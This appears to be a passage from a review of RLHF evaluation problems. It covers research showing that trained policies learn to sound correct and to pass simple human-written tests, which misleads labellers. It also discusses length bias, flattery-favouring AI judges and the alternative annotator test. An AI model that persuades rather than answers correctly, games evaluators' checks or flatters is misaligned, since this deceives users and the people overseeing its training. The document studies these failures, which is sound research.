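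In the follow-up *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the story experiment's code and found serious problems. Training had cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer, and the reward model never saw the story. When a policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise one, the policy can only improve by making its answers sound right.

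Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, and the newer model or the reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

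The researchers did not repeat the study with people. A policy that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody measured whether training had made those errors more convincing. The researchers also did not test the other two versions, although they found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems. Only the story experiments used rewards based on human judgements.

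The original experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Training can teach the policy to persuade rather than to be correct when neither the policy nor the source of the reward can determine what is true. This is unlikely for a question that the policy can answer and a labeller can check, but more plausible for work that is beyond the labeller's knowledge or too long to read in the time allowed.

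### Experts, time and tools

Hiring experts should reduce errors that come from ignorance. In the 2023 study of confident wording, the researchers found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed. But the lawyers' choices depended heavily on length. No group of non-experts judged the lawyers' or the clinicians' pairs, so it is unclear how much expertise helped.

Asking experts to rate accuracy separately can correct some of their choices, but not errors they did not notice. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's choice whenever the clinician had rated the rejected response as safer or more accurate. This changed the order of the models in their ranking, although the figures above imply that it affected at most about 6% of the comparisons.

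Detailed rubrics are not a simple solution either. The lawyers' rubric scores favoured the response meant to be better only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct choices, and scoring took more than twice as long. However, much of the direct choices' advantage came from response length. When the responses were equally long, direct choices favoured the one meant to be better an estimated 57% of the time. That is close to the rubric result, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

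More time would probably help evaluators judge the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Reading that much takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators had three minutes. Readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so the gain is unknown, and a team that spent 15 minutes on each judgement instead of three would collect a fifth as many comparisons in the same total time. In the programming task, people spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

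Tools help only if they can detect errors that the policy has not already learned to hide, and if labellers have a reason to use them. On that task, false approvals rose by 18 points even though labellers could run the code, because the policy had learned to pass the kind of simple test that people write. Anthropic's workers could have opened the links but often didn't.

### Correcting for length

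If the reward model learns that longer answers win, a developer can balance the training pairs by length or subtract a penalty for length. But some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which balancing the data weakened the link between length and reward but lowered accuracy. On prompts where labellers rightly or wrongly preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

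*BA-DPO* (2026) compared several corrections on MultiPref. Ordinary DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in a small model and 68 tokens longer in a larger one. An existing correction, R-DPO, removed 77–89% of this increase but overcorrected, so the policy preferred the shorter response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also notes that existing methods often overcorrect.

*BA-DPO* also tested Group-DRO, a method for groups of labellers who differ. Group-DRO changed neither the length of the answers nor the policy's reliance on length, because a bias that every labeller shares creates no difference between groups. The paper's own method learns how much of the preference for length to treat as bias. Someone still has to identify length as the problem first, and no statistical correction can determine from the choices alone whether labellers valued the extra content or only the extra words.

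### AI critiques and AI judges

A labeller who cannot find an error unaided might recognise it when a language model points it out. Wen and colleagues list several such aids, including written critiques, automatically generated tests and debates between models. They note that most research on these aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters here.

Critiques can also introduce errors. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are wrong, and a labeller working alone approves 13 of them, about the rate for the trained story policy. The labeller never rejects a correct response. A critic that exposes half of the missed errors reduces these to 6.5. But if it also raises a convincing but false objection to 10% of the 80 correct responses, the labeller wrongly rejects eight, and total mistakes rise from 13 to 14.5. Researchers testing critiques therefore have to count the correct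 responses that labellers reject as well as the wrong ones they catch.

Replacing some labellers with AI judges exchanges one set of biases for another. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose the flattering version of a response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. AI judges also favour longer responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, doubling a response's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher on one set of questions and up to three places higher in longer conversations.

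The judge's instructions can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy or social harmony, and against rubrics that played the same values down. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions, so the experiment doesn't establish the effect of a typical rubric.

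Given these differences, each pair could go to whichever judge is less likely to be wrong about it. People seem the better choice when one response flatters the user, while a model that can search the web might be better at checking a long list of references. Neither is a safe choice when the responses differ in length.

Often an AI judge labels every pair, and people review those on which it is unsure or disagrees with a first human label. This works when the judge and the first human labeler make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 20% of pairs independently, they disagree on 32% of pairs and are both wrong on only 4%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, so disagreement reveals none of the errors. Having someone with time to check the facts review a random sample of the pairs on which they agree would show how often both are wrong.

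### The alternative annotator test

Before handing any pairs to an AI judge, a team needs to know whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that needs only a small sample:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples.
2. The team leaves out one person and checks, for each example, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people's labels. A tie counts in favour of both.
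3. A statistical test asks whether the model does at least as well as the person, after an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster.
4. The team repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model is at least as close as the first person on 88 of 100 examples, and the person is at least as close as the model on 85. An allowance of 0.1 lowers the score the model has to beat from 0.85 to 0.75. The model's score of 0.88 is about two and a half standard errors above 0.75, so it wins this comparison. Without the allowance, its lead of 0.03 could easily be chance. The choice of allowance can therefore decide the result, and a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

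Averaging the model's scores against each person gives the average advantage probability, which estimates how often the model is as good as or better than a randomly chosen labeller. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one of the four prompting methods. Trying up to 24 combinations of model and prompt makes a pass more likely, so a team should choose one combination before running the test.

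The test measures how closely a model matches human labellers, so it is unsuitable for detecting errors they share. If 80% of labellers prefer flattering answers on some kind of question, a model that always picks flattery will match them 80% of the time, while two typical labellers will match each other 68% of the time. That model passes, and one that always picks the candid answer fails because it matches only 20% of labels. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares the model and the labellers with a single expert. If that expert has checked the facts, a model that is right where most labellers are wrong can pass.
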